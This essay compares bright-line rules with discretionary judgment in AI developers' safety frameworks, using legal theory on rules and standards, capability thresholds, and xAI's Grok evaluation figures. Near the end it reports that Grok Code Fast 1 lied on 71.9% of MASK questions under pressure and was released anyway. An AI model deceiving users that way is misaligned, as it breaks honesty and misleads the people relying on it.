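# Bright-Line Rules and Expert Judgment in Acting on AI Evaluation Results

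## What has to be decided once a model has been evaluated?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause a catastrophe, such as coaching a novice through making a biological weapon. Somebody then has to decide whether the results change anything. A company can settle that beforehand with a bright-line rule, which specifies a condition and what follows if it is met, so that applying the rule takes little judgment. Or it can rely on discretion and let people with authority weigh the evidence once they have it. Most companies mix the two. The mix matters most when the results are unclear, as they often are for the strongest models.

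A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do, or help a person do, in a field where the harm could be very large. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that they most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For biological weapons, Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) starts from a test that nobody could run. Researchers would give a laboratory and the model to determined people with no relevant training, ask them to produce and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had only search engines and textbooks. The difference between the groups' results would be the model's uplift.

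Practical tests approximate this. Researchers can substitute a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties and test only the hardest steps, though that is still slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert answer novices by chat in place of the model, note where the novices need help, and turn the transcripts into automated questions. In 2024 most evaluations were inexpensive ones in which the model answered biology or chemistry questions.

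A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a company has said it needs stronger safeguards, or must halt. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, covers a model that gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice trying to create a known biological threat. That definition concerns what people could do in the world, while an evaluation yields a score on a task, so somebody has to connect the two. The published policy that ties thresholds to safeguards is a safety framework. Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework. (OpenAI's wording here and below dates from 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that the company was revising it.)

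After evaluating a model, a company must decide whether to continue training it, whether to let its own staff use it, whether to release it and to whom, what safeguards to add, and whether to halt altogether. Anthropic (2023) separated deployment risks, which come from people using a model, from containment risks, which come from merely possessing one, since a thief could copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A company can deal with misuse by filtering requests or withholding the model. To prevent theft, it needs better security, and it may also need to stop training until that security exists. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) arranges these decisions in three stages, research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI reports that it has paused internal training and held back one model,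 GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time.

### The if-then commitment

In most frameworks, the developer promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place, and that it will delay release or development if necessary. The idea took shape in 2023 at ARC Evals, the group that became METR. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a developer should state which observations would make it unsafe to continue, which protections it needs, how it will catch early warnings, whether it is prepared to pause if protections lag, and how others can check that it kept its promises.

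Conditional commitments were appealing partly for political reasons. People who thought catastrophe was near and people who thought it was too early to worry could accept the same commitment, because each group expected the evidence to support its view. METR added that this approach depended on the evaluations being accurate enough.

Anthropic's first policy came out on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's text, but it credits the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals for the approach. It set up AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic committed itself to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not meet the safeguard level its models required. This first framework of its type already contained both a judgment and a bright line, as the two triggers for the third level, ASL-3, show. A model reached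 ASL-3 if it "substantially" raised the risk of catastrophic misuse over what search engines and textbooks already allowed, a standard with no number attached, or if it reached a 50% aggregate success rate on a listed set of tasks to do with autonomous replication.

According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had done so by December 2025. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, identifies six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds, and the European Union's Code of Practice asks for measurable risk tiers.

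The commitment weakened as more companies adopted it. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. In the latest proposal, OpenAI's leaders call for shared industry limits, with each company showing adequate safeguards before its models pass one, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December. The leaders did not specify who would enforce the limits.

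### Trigger, finding, consequence, amendment

Two companies can publish if-then commitments that sound alike but constrain them to very different degrees. A framework can be strict or loose at four points: the trigger (what the company measures), the finding (the declaration by a named person or body that the model has crossed the line), the consequence (what must then happen), and amendment (who may change the text).

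The frameworks that METR compared differ on all four points. For the trigger, xAI uses a number and will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries. Magic, which builds coding models, committed to setting up full dangerous-capability testing once a model passed 50% on a coding benchmark. Neither figure measures a dangerous capability, since xAI's measures how reliably the model refuses and Magic's measures general coding skill. Microsoft prefers qualitative levels, arguing that they allow flexibility while the science is young.

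Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The finding is left to their judgment, but if it is Critical, the higher of the framework's two thresholds, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind recommends security levels for models that reach its thresholds, but it may instead go ahead where it "otherwise assess[es]" that the existing security is adequate.

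Magic needs its board's approval, with input from outside advisers, to raise its benchmark threshold. At Microsoft, a review by the Chief Responsible AI Officer is enough. Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the third version, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily see the policy as the company "binding ourselves to the mast", although Anthropic had always been able to revise it.

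An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A developer has just trained a model called Heron. It answers 63% of a fixed set of laboratory troubleshooting questions. In a trial with a harmless organism, 9 of 20 novices using Heron complete the procedure, against 6 of 20 using only the internet, a difference that could easily be luck. A rival already sells a comparable model, and Heron's launch is three weeks away. The developer might have either of these frameworks:

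| Point | Strict framework | Loose framework |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A score of 60% or more on the question set | The model "could meaningfully help" a novice build a weapon |
| Finding | An outside laboratory runs the test, and its score is final | The chief executive decides after hearing the safety team |
| Consequence | No release, and no training of a stronger model, until listed safeguards pass inspection | Safeguards "in proportion to the risk" |
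| Amendment | Changes apply only to models whose training has not begun | The company may revise the text at any time |

Under the strict framework, the case can be decided in an afternoon. Once the laboratory reports Heron's score of 63%, the company must call off the launch and stop work on Heron's successor, and it may not take the trial into account. If Heron did well only because the questions had leaked into its training data, the company has stopped a harmless model and can't restart it until the safeguards are ready. If Heron had instead scored 58% but 16 of the 20 novices had succeeded with its help, the strict framework would have allowed the launch.

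Under the loose framework, the safety team writes a memo in which it can truthfully report a high quiz score, a trial with no clear effect, and a rival's comparable model already on sale. The chief executive may conclude that Heron doesn't meaningfully help anyone and launch on time, or conclude that it might and spend two months building filters. Either decision complies with the framework, and an outsider who had read it could not have predicted which she would make. But with the changed numbers, she can stop the launch because of the trial, which the strict framework forbids anyone to do.

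Real frameworks are strict at some points and loose at others, and one loose provision can make the strict ones ineffective. If the developer keeps the first three strict provisions but may amend at will, it can move the line to 65% the night before the launch. If it keeps the 60% line but lets the chief executive rule on whether the test was valid, she can use suspected contamination to reject any unwelcome score. A strict provision can also distort how another is applied. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis, Williams and Freund relay Anthropic's argument that the heavy consequences its earlier policy attached to reaching a threshold gave it an incentive not to declare one reached.

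### Ruling a threshold out

Heron's original results don't establish whether it is dangerous or safe. Ruling out a threshold means showing, with enough confidence, that the model lies below it. "Not shown to be dangerous" is a much weaker claim, since it is true of a model that failed every relevant test of dangerous capabilities, a model nobody has tested, and Heron. Of these, only the model that failed the tests can be described as "shown not to be dangerous", and only if the tests were good.

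Most evaluations are better at ruling out danger than at proving it, because developers make them easier than the real task. A model that can't answer textbook questions is unlikely to guide someone through a weapons project, as the Carnegie Endowment's primer argues, but one that can answer them may still be no use in a laboratory. In an invented example, a dangerous model would pass an easy quiz 99% of the time, a harmless one would pass 70% of the time, and the testers start with a 10% suspicion that the model is dangerous. If the model fails, that probability drops to about 0.4%, but if it passes, the probability rises only to about 14%. Once nearly every new model passes, the quiz provides almost no evidence either way.

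A model that fails an evaluation might have succeeded with better prompts, further training or more tools, so OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. The Carnegie primer concludes that nobody will probably ever be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely. Any framework that requires ruling one out therefore depends on someone's judgment of how much confidence is enough, unless the text sets a score that counts as enough.

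Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of its quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. It supported an extensive laboratory trial, and those results were ambiguous too. Such trials also take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

For a model in this zone, the framework's rule for cases of doubt may matter more than the exact threshold. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the company could keep the lower safeguard level only while it was confident that its models were sufficiently far below the thresholds, so doubt counted in favour of more protection. G42, another of the twelve companies, responds to the same doubt with deeper testing to find out whether the model has met the threshold. A company makes a precautionary designation when it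 treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it cannot rule that out. Anthropic did this in May 2025 when it activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4.

### What each side fears

People who distrust fixed lines worry mostly that they will misfire. METR cautioned at the outset that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch real warning signs without constant false alarms. Nearly three years later, Anthropic still wrote that it could not say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations would decide whether a model had passed a threshold. Its policy now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe, and Anthropic concedes that under this approach one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

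The opposite worry is that commercial pressure will influence the decision. The Carnegie primer, which favours if-then commitments, warns that in the long run voluntary promises won't stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. This can happen without bad faith. Every line of the Heron memo was true, but a chief executive with a launch in three weeks could still read it as permission. Such decisions are also hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve companies, found commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54% on the assessment's scale, three times the median.

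Supporters of bright-line rules and supporters of expert judgment disagree less about discretion to be more careful than a rule requires than about discretion to proceed when a rule requires a developer to stop. Anthropic says in its log of policy updates that it remains free to pause development even where its policy does not require it, and supporters of bright lines have little reason to object. METR allowed some discretion to proceed from the beginning. Its 2023 text included an escape clause, a provision stating in advance when a developer may set a commitment aside. A developer could keep scaling if it believed that other companies' scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted every other way of preventing them, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

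## When does legal theory favour a rule, and when a standard?

Lawyers usually introduce the choice between a rule and a standard with two railway-crossing cases. In *Baltimore and Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), a train had killed Nathan Goodman as he drove a truck over a crossing where a building blocked much of his view up the line. His widow sued and won before a jury, but the US Supreme Court overturned the verdict. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the Court, held that a driver who can't otherwise be sure that no train is near must stop and get out to look. He accepted that juries normally decide whether somebody was careful enough, but thought that judges should settle the matter for good where the right conduct was clear.

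Seven years later the Court heard *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934). John Pokora had stopped his truck at a four-track crossing in Springfield, Illinois, where boxcars standing on the first track hid the main line. He listened, heard nothing and drove forward, and a passenger train hit him. The lower courts ruled against him because he had not got out to look. Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote that getting out would probably have done no good. A train moving at 30 miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds, so the line could have been clear when Pokora looked but not by the time he had climbed back in and reached it. Cardozo limited *Goodman* and left it to a jury to decide whether Pokora had taken reasonable care.

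Holmes wrote a rule, and Cardozo returned to a standard, the general test of reasonable care. Under the rule, drivers would have known exactly what to do, and courts would not have had to decide the same point after every crossing accident. The rule worked badly in Springfield because crossings differ in ways Holmes had not allowed for.

### How often the question comes up

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the costs of the two forms. He distinguishes them only by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court gives a standard its content afterwards. For example, a rule might list the chemicals that a factory may not release into a river, while a standard would forbid releasing hazardous chemicals and leave a court to decide after a spill whether the chemical was hazardous. The rule costs more to write because somebody has to research the chemicals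 in advance, but the standard costs more each time a factory manager has to predict a court's decision or a court has to make one.

Suppose that a rule costs 500 to write and 5 per use, while a standard costs 100 to write and 45 per use. The rule costs 400 more to write but saves 40 per use, so the two break even at 10 uses. With only 3 uses, the standard is cheaper, at a total of 235 against 515 for the rule. With 100 uses, the rule costs 1,000 and the standard 4,600.

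Frontier AI seems to be near the low end of this range. A developer might run its full set of dangerous-capability evaluations on only a handful of models a year, and each model may differ from the last in what it can do and which tests still challenge it. Rules also go out of date. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the example of a safety device that is too expensive to require one year and cheap enough to require the next. A rule about the device would need rewriting, while a standard that calls for all cost-justified precautions would not. If a developer had to rewrite its rule after every 8 models, the rule would always cost more than the standard, at 540 for each batch of 8 against 460 for the first batch and 360 for later ones. Anthropic's nine versions in under three years give some idea of how often a developer may want to rewrite its rule, although a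 new version can change things other than thresholds.

The choice also depends on whether a decision concerns past or future conduct. Most of the theory concerns accidents and other past conduct, where the law works by influencing people in advance. Deciding whether to release a model concerns future conduct, so it is closer to granting a licence. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, observes that careful adjudication is worth more in such cases because the outcome directly controls what happens next, and that it matters less whether people could have learned the details beforehand. This is another reason to examine each model closely once it exists.

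Counting only launches understates how often a rule or standard is used, though. Engineers deciding how to train the next model need to know which results would trigger stronger safeguards, and the security staff who would build them need to know well in advance. If each of them has to guess what the chief executive will conclude, the company repeats the extra work of applying a standard many times for a single model. Kaplow's calculation covers these people as well as the final decision-maker. The case for standards is therefore stronger for the final release decision than for the preparations before it.

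Posner, in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, doubts that anyone could calculate whether a rule or a standard costs less. Lawmakers would need to know the cost of writing the rule, the cost of enforcing the standard, the price of legal advice, and the chance of an accident with and without that advice. Hearings thorough enough to produce these numbers would also teach them what the law ought to require, so they might as well write the rule. Before holding narrower hearings, they would have to work out whether those were worth the money, which raises the same problem. Posner notes that legislatures in practice mostly copy earlier laws. AI developers have likewise modelled their frameworks on earlier ones. The comparison still identifies which factors to consider, and Posner grants that this is a fair defence of economic models in general, but a developer could not calculate the break-even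 point.

### Rules that catch too much or too little

The figures so far leave out the harm from wrong answers. A rule is over-inclusive when it forbids conduct that its purpose gives no reason to forbid, and under-inclusive when it allows conduct that it ought to stop. Korobkin imagines a town that bans noise above 100 decibels after ten at night to prevent people from needlessly keeping their neighbours awake. A man can then play his stereo at 99 decibels beside a sleeping neighbour's window, even if he could easily have used headphones. Korobkin adds that such a line can shape people's sense of decency, so that considerate neighbours also come to regard 99 decibels as acceptable. His example of over-inclusion is a rule that makes every manufacturer fit a safety device, including those whose designs make it useless.

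The strict framework in the invented Heron case could err in both directions, and such errors change the earlier arithmetic. Suppose the rule gives the wrong answer in one case out of five, and each mistake costs 100. Mistakes then add an average of 20 to each use, so the rule costs 25 a use against 45 for the standard and breaks even after 20 uses. If the rule errs in two cases out of five, it costs 45 a use, the same as the standard, and never repays the cost of writing it. These figures are generous to the standard, because they assume that whoever applies it makes no mistakes.

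How much an error matters depends on what the rule forbids or permits. A ban on leaving any litter in a park also covers apple cores, which rot, but Korobkin points out that picnickers lose little by carrying them home. Both kinds of error are serious in frontier AI, where stopping a harmless model may lose the developer a launch and passing a dangerous one could kill many people. A developer can make the second error less likely by setting the line lower, but this causes more false alarms, so the worse it thinks a missed danger would be, the more over-inclusion it should accept.

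It is tempting to conclude that standards are subtle and rules crude. Kaplow treats that as a confusion between two questions: when somebody decides what the law requires, and how many distinctions the law draws. Tax codes are rules, and they draw far more distinctions than a jury would if someone simply asked it for a fair tax bill. Standards can be crude in practice because courts have limited time, and nobody commissions a stack of expert studies for a minor accident. All four combinations are possible for an AI developer:

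| | Few distinctions | Many distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| **Decided in advance** | Any model that scores 60% on a question set needs stronger safeguards | A long protocol sets separate limits for each pathogen, type of user and form of access |
| **Decided afterwards** | The chief executive reads a two-page memo and chooses | Outside biologists review every result for two months and then choose |

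A developer that objects to a single cut-off score could therefore write a more detailed rule instead of relying on discretion. Discretion exercised three weeks before a launch may well be cruder than a protocol that specialists prepared the year before. But detail has a drawback when people report on themselves, as AI developers do when they test their own models. Kaplow warns that greater precision leads some people to gather information only to work out how best to report what they did, not to behave better. A protocol with separate limits for each type of user might lead to debate about which type a trial's volunteers belonged to.

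### Whether to trust the person deciding

The debate goes beyond cost and fit. Sullivan's *The Justices of Rules and Standards* (1992), a review of a Supreme Court term, collects the main claims on each side. Supporters of rules say that rules treat like cases alike, let people plan and leave judges less room for their own preferences. Supporters of standards reply that rules also treat unlike cases alike and go out of date, and that a judge who applies a standard has to consider the facts of the case and give reasons. In the Heron case, the strict framework didn't require anyone to explain why the model was dangerous, while the loose one at least produced a memo that others could dispute.

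Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, suspected that people who argue about whether to use rules or standards are also arguing about substance. He traced both disputes to a single conflict running through a century and a half of moral, economic and political argument. In his account, rules go with individualism, because they let people pursue their own interests up to the line, and standards go with altruism, because they make each party consider the other. That pairing fits frontier AI badly, since many of those who ask for bright lines want developers to give up profit for other people's safety. Kennedy's suspicion is still useful, because someone who expects developers to go ahead too readily has a reason to favour whichever form stops them more often, whatever its legal merits, and someone who thinks the risks are overstated has a reason to favour whichever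 form stops them less often.

Sunstein's *Problems with Rules* (1995) is more even-handed. Sunstein recognised that a rule can settle a matter among people who disagree about the reasons behind it, and if-then commitments had much the same appeal in 2023. He also warned that rigid rules can move discretion to a place where fewer people see it. If a statute fixes the sentence for a crime, prosecutors gain power by choosing which crime to charge. Likewise, if an AI developer uses a fixed score as its trigger, the real decision could move to the staff who choose the prompts, the number of attempts and the version of the model to test.

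Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) makes the argument for rules that bears most directly on self-interested deciders. It treats a rule as a generalisation that people follow even in cases where it serves its purpose badly. Somebody who departs from the rule whenever that would serve its purpose better is deciding case by case. Following a rule will therefore sometimes produce a worse result than an ideal judge would have reached. It can still make sense, because the actual judge may be biased, hurried or badly informed, and a rule takes certain decisions out of that person's hands. Whether the rule does better overall is an empirical question that depends on who would otherwise decide and how well they would do it (the record of expert override in other fields is discussed later).

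Schauer later argued in *The Convergence of Rules and Standards* (2003) that rules and standards grow alike in use, because people tend to soften rules with exceptions and harden standards into tests and sub-rules. Korobkin describes the same movement along a spectrum. A 65 mile-an-hour speed limit remains a rule if courts occasionally excuse a driver who is rushing a sick friend to hospital, but it becomes something like a standard of reasonable speed if they excuse speeding often and unpredictably. Conversely, a law may require landlords to provide "habitable" apartments. Once courts treat the first decision against an unheated apartment as settling all later ones, that standard includes a rule about heating.

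Over time, a rule in a safety framework could come to work like a standard, or a standard like a rule. If a company decides that one high score was the result of contamination, it will ask whether the next high score was too, and its numerical threshold will have an exception. If its safety team finds that a model with certain results "meaningfully" helps novices, colleagues will compare later models with that one, and those results will start to work as a numerical threshold. This convergence makes the original wording less important, but the choice between a rule and a standard still matters because a developer has to do something visible to soften a rule, such as declaring a test invalid, whereas it can read a vague phrase generously without announcing anything.

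### A decider with something to gain

Korobkin's main contribution was to ask how the comparison between rules and standards changes when people do not behave like the rational actors of economic theory. In that theory, a vague law makes cautious people stay well clear of anything that might be illegal. He cites experiments that point the other way. Participants playing the plaintiff or the defendant read the same description of a lawsuit, and each side thought the facts favoured it. People who read ambiguous facts in their own favour will sincerely believe that they drive at a reasonable speed, and a rule gives them less to interpret.

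An AI company that asks itself whether a model "meaningfully" helps a novice is in a similar position, with far more money at stake than the participants had. The experiments show that a reading can be biased without being dishonest. But the participants were playing assigned roles in a dispute, so the results don't show how large the effect would be in a company with some staff whose job is to look for danger.

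Korobkin also describes hindsight bias, which makes people who know that an event happened overestimate how predictable it was. Judges who apply a standard after an accident may therefore condemn conduct that was reasonable at the time. The bias would not affect a developer deciding on a release, because it doesn't yet know whether harm will follow, but it would affect a court or regulator reviewing the release after a disaster. A developer that proceeded on a defensible judgment might then wish it had followed a fixed rule. Korobkin suggests that reviewers are less prone to hindsight bias when they can compare conduct with the usual practice in the trade. In an industry with a dozen frontier developers, however, the companies under review would themselves have set that practice.

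*Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) examines a different advantage of the interested party, which is that it knows things the rule-maker doesn't. In the main example, a regulator wants banks to hold more capital to make the banking system safer, unless this would cost them too much. Only the bank knows its costs. A regulator that uses a rule must fix the requirement in advance from its own estimate. If it instead announces a standard, such as "take due care", it can infer banks' costs from what they do before setting the requirement, but banks that guess the requirement wrongly then have to pay to adjust.

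A single bank, or a few large ones, can exploit this. Suppose, using invented figures that follow the structure of the model, that extra capital is worth 10 to everyone else and costs the bank 6 if its costs are low and 14 if they are high. The regulator wants only a low-cost bank to hold the capital. Under a standard, a low-cost bank can begin with little capital. If catching up later adds 5 to its costs, the total of 11 exceeds the benefit of 10, so a regulator that weighs costs against benefits will not make it catch up. The bank foresees this and saves the 6. Under a rule, the regulator moves first and should require the capital whenever it thinks the bank is more likely than not to have low costs. A low-cost bank then complies for 6, which leaves society 4 better off. If the bank's costs turn out to be high, the rule leaves society 4 worse off.

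A frontier developer is more like the single bank than like one of many small ones. If protection against the theft of model weights costs more to add after training than before, a developer that puts it off makes a later demand look disproportionate, even without intending to. A rule that requires the protection before training starts removes the advantage of delay. But Kotowski and colleagues find that standards become more attractive when the regulator is very unsure what to require, as is the case with AI, and that the regulator can often learn something useful even from firms that act strategically. Their model also assumes the benefit of compliance is known, whereas for a dangerous capability the size of the risk is the main thing in dispute. Private information therefore supports a rule for safeguards that are expensive to add late, but is much less help in deciding where a capability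 threshold should lie.

### When one company is legislator, judge and subject

This theory assumes that different people write the law, apply it and are subject to it. Holmes had no stake in Goodman's truck or in the railway. The regulator in the capital example may misjudge a bank's costs, but it doesn't own the bank. A company that adopts a safety framework drafts the thresholds, decides whether its model has reached one, and bears the cost of whatever follows. Kaplow says the benefits of detailed rules extend to private arrangements, including the internal organisation of firms, so the comparison is still worth making, but several of the theory's results change when one company fills all three roles.

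The first change concerns whose costs count. Kaplow and Posner add up the costs to everyone. Suppose a strict rule would stop two harmless models in ten, at a cost to the developer of 100 each, while an executive's judgment would stop no harmless models but would release one dangerous one, at a cost of 1,000 to the public and 50 to the developer. Society would lose 200 under the rule and 1,050 under the executive's judgment, but the developer would lose 200 under the rule and only 50 under the executive's judgment. A company could therefore make the legal theorists' comparison honestly, counting only its own costs, and choose the form that is worse for society.

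When a company sets its own rules, the problem of private information that Kotowski and colleagues describe also changes. The company knows its own costs, so the problem instead arises between its product teams and its board, or between the company and the public. Their case for rules also depends on the regulator keeping its word. They assume that it will enforce an announced requirement even against a bank for which compliance turns out to be too expensive, because failing to enforce its own rules may harm the regulator. A company that can amend its framework the night before a launch isn't bound in this way. Writing a number into its policy therefore does much less to prevent strategic behaviour than it would for a regulator, unless breaking or changing the policy has consequences for the company.

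Clear wording also serves a different audience here. Drivers needed to know in advance what Holmes expected of them, but a company doesn't need notice of its own intentions. Clear wording most helps outsiders who are trying to tell whether the company kept its promises. Korobkin observes that mistakes in applying a rule tend to be more obvious than mistakes in applying a standard, and so easier to correct on appeal. No appeal court reviews the decisions of a developer's chief executive, and outsiders can spot a misapplied rule only if they also see the test results. If the scores are secret, a clear threshold helps them little more than a vague one. Laws that require developers to publish their frameworks and follow them could provide some of this missing review.

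Companies can partly rebuild the separation internally. A board can set the thresholds, a safety team without launch targets can decide whether a model has crossed them, and the teams that build the model can be bound by that decision. The legal arguments then apply largely unchanged, including the argument for rules where the people deciding have reason to favour one answer. But if one executive can replace the safety team, overrule its decision and propose new wording to the board, one person again holds all three roles, and it matters much less whether the framework uses a numerical rule or a general standard.

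## Can a capability threshold be applied mechanically?

A threshold is mechanical if any two people with the same test results must reach the same finding. Most published thresholds fall well short of that, because someone has to decide which scores satisfy their wording. xAI, which makes the Grok models, came closest to using plain numbers. It adopted two numerical limits in August 2025, released a model that far exceeded one of them the same month, and had dropped both from its framework by the end of June 2026.

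### The wording and the people who apply it

OpenAI grades models by the kind of harm they could lead to. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a High model as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could introduce unprecedented ones. OpenAI defines these levels separately for each field. For AI research, the 2025 text places High at the point where a model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024. Someone has to estimate what those extra engineers would have achieved before applying this threshold, even though it sounds concrete, because there is no record to look up.

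Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.0 of its framework, the level for weapons covers models that help people with low or moderate resources enough to cause severe additional harm in expectation. Applying this threshold requires estimating how many such people there are and how often they would succeed.

Anthropic has reworded its AI research threshold several times. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, one part for models that could fully automate entry-level research and the other for models that could dramatically speed up the scaling of AI. Version 3.0, from February 2026, used a threshold that looked more like a measurement, in which AI compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities were advancing twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as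 productive. If a model doubled every researcher's output but the company had no more computing power for experiments, overall progress might speed up by only 30%, and the company would have crossed the threshold on the second reading but not the first. Version 3.1 specified that the threshold referred to capabilities, but someone still has to estimate how fast AI would have advanced without the model's help.

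| Developer | Form of the threshold | Who makes the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Verbal, with a rate of progress for AI research | Under the 2024 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy |
| OpenAI | Verbal, at two levels | The chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation |
| Google DeepMind | Verbal, in terms of expected harm | Internal governance bodies |
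| xAI | Numerical limits on behaviour from August 2025, verbal by June 2026 | Nobody named |

The last column matters because these thresholds are not mechanical, and different people could reach different findings. At OpenAI, the finding can rest partly on expert opinion even when a test result prompts it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in its unreleased model Astra, a conclusion it based on its evaluations "in addition to expert assessments".

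### Turning a sentence into a score

Companies use proxy tests, which measure something easier to observe than the ability the threshold describes. xAI (2025) describes how it chose its tests in a framework last updated on 30 December. It started with the steps of making a biological weapon, which are planning, designing the agent, building it, testing it and trying again. With specialists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and elsewhere, it identified the points where help would matter most, such as getting around controls on restricted supplies. It also chose public benchmarks of related knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) tests whether models can troubleshoot laboratory work, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, and BioLP-bench tests whether models can find a mistake in a laboratory protocol.

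To interpret the scores, xAI compares them with human results. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, lists five biology tests:

| Test | Grok 4.20 | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology questions | 91% | 61% |
| VCT, troubleshooting virology work | 54% | 22% |
| ProtocolQA, troubleshooting common protocols | 79% | 79% |
| FigQA, reading scientific figures | 66% | 77% |
| CloningScenarios, planning genetic cloning | 67% | 60% |

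Whether Grok 4.20 has reached human level depends on how its results on the five tests are combined. It has if beating the human baseline on one test or on most of them is enough, but not if it must do so on all five. xAI published no rule for combining the results. It wrote that the model did worse than people on both FigQA and CloningScenarios, although its table shows the model ahead on CloningScenarios. The sentence is almost identical to one in the card for the previous model, Grok 4.1, which scored 46% on CloningScenarios. xAI seems to have kept the same assessment even though the score had risen above the baseline.

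xAI also cautioned that the human figures probably understate what experienced specialists can do. It responded to the results by filtering requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge, which was a sensible precaution, but no score in the table required it.

For cyberattacks, xAI used a different comparison. Grok 4.20 solved 53% of a set of hacking challenges, and the company concluded that the model did not substantially increase the risk because it did not exceed "the current frontier of capabilities". This test is easy to apply, but its threshold rises as competitors release stronger models. If every developer reasoned this way, each could release a model slightly stronger than its last one without any of them being judged to have raised the risk.

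Anthropic's first policy required a safety margin equal to a sixfold scale-up of the model, which was more precise than its tests could verify. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations in one field were not designed to establish that margin and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. It relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. Some of its tests had also left out basic ways of getting better performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Two testers who differed on such points could give the same model different scores on the same questions.

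For its AI research threshold, Anthropic has relied partly on asking its own staff whether a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. The resulting figure is a count of judgments by people who know what a "yes" would mean for their employer, though they also know the work better than any outside examiner could. In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that reaching this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

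### xAI's two numbers

The limits in xAI's 2025 framework needed much less interpretation. The limit of 1 in 20 restricted queries applied to an internal biology and chemistry benchmark. The company also required a model to be dishonest on fewer than half the questions in MASK, a public test of honesty. In MASK, the model first answers a question under pressure to lie, then is asked separately what it believes. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and contradicts it. Anyone with the scores could apply these limits, though neither test measures whether the model could help someone build a weapon if its safeguards failed.

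xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because it taught the model to answer any request that showed no clear criminal intent. The company wrote that the result did not "pose serious concerns" because it expected people to use the model for coding and not as a general assistant, though it acknowledged elsewhere in the card that the model could serve as a general-purpose chatbot. The card does not mention the 50% limit. The framework contained no exemption for coding models, so the model failed on the framework's plain wording, but xAI still released it.

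| Model and date of card | Dishonesty rate | Version of the test | Limit in the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | 71.9% | Original MASK | Under 50% |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | Original MASK | Under 50% |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 27% | Modified by xAI | Under 50% |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | 0.67% | Regraded by xAI | None |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 1.90% | Regraded by xAI | None |

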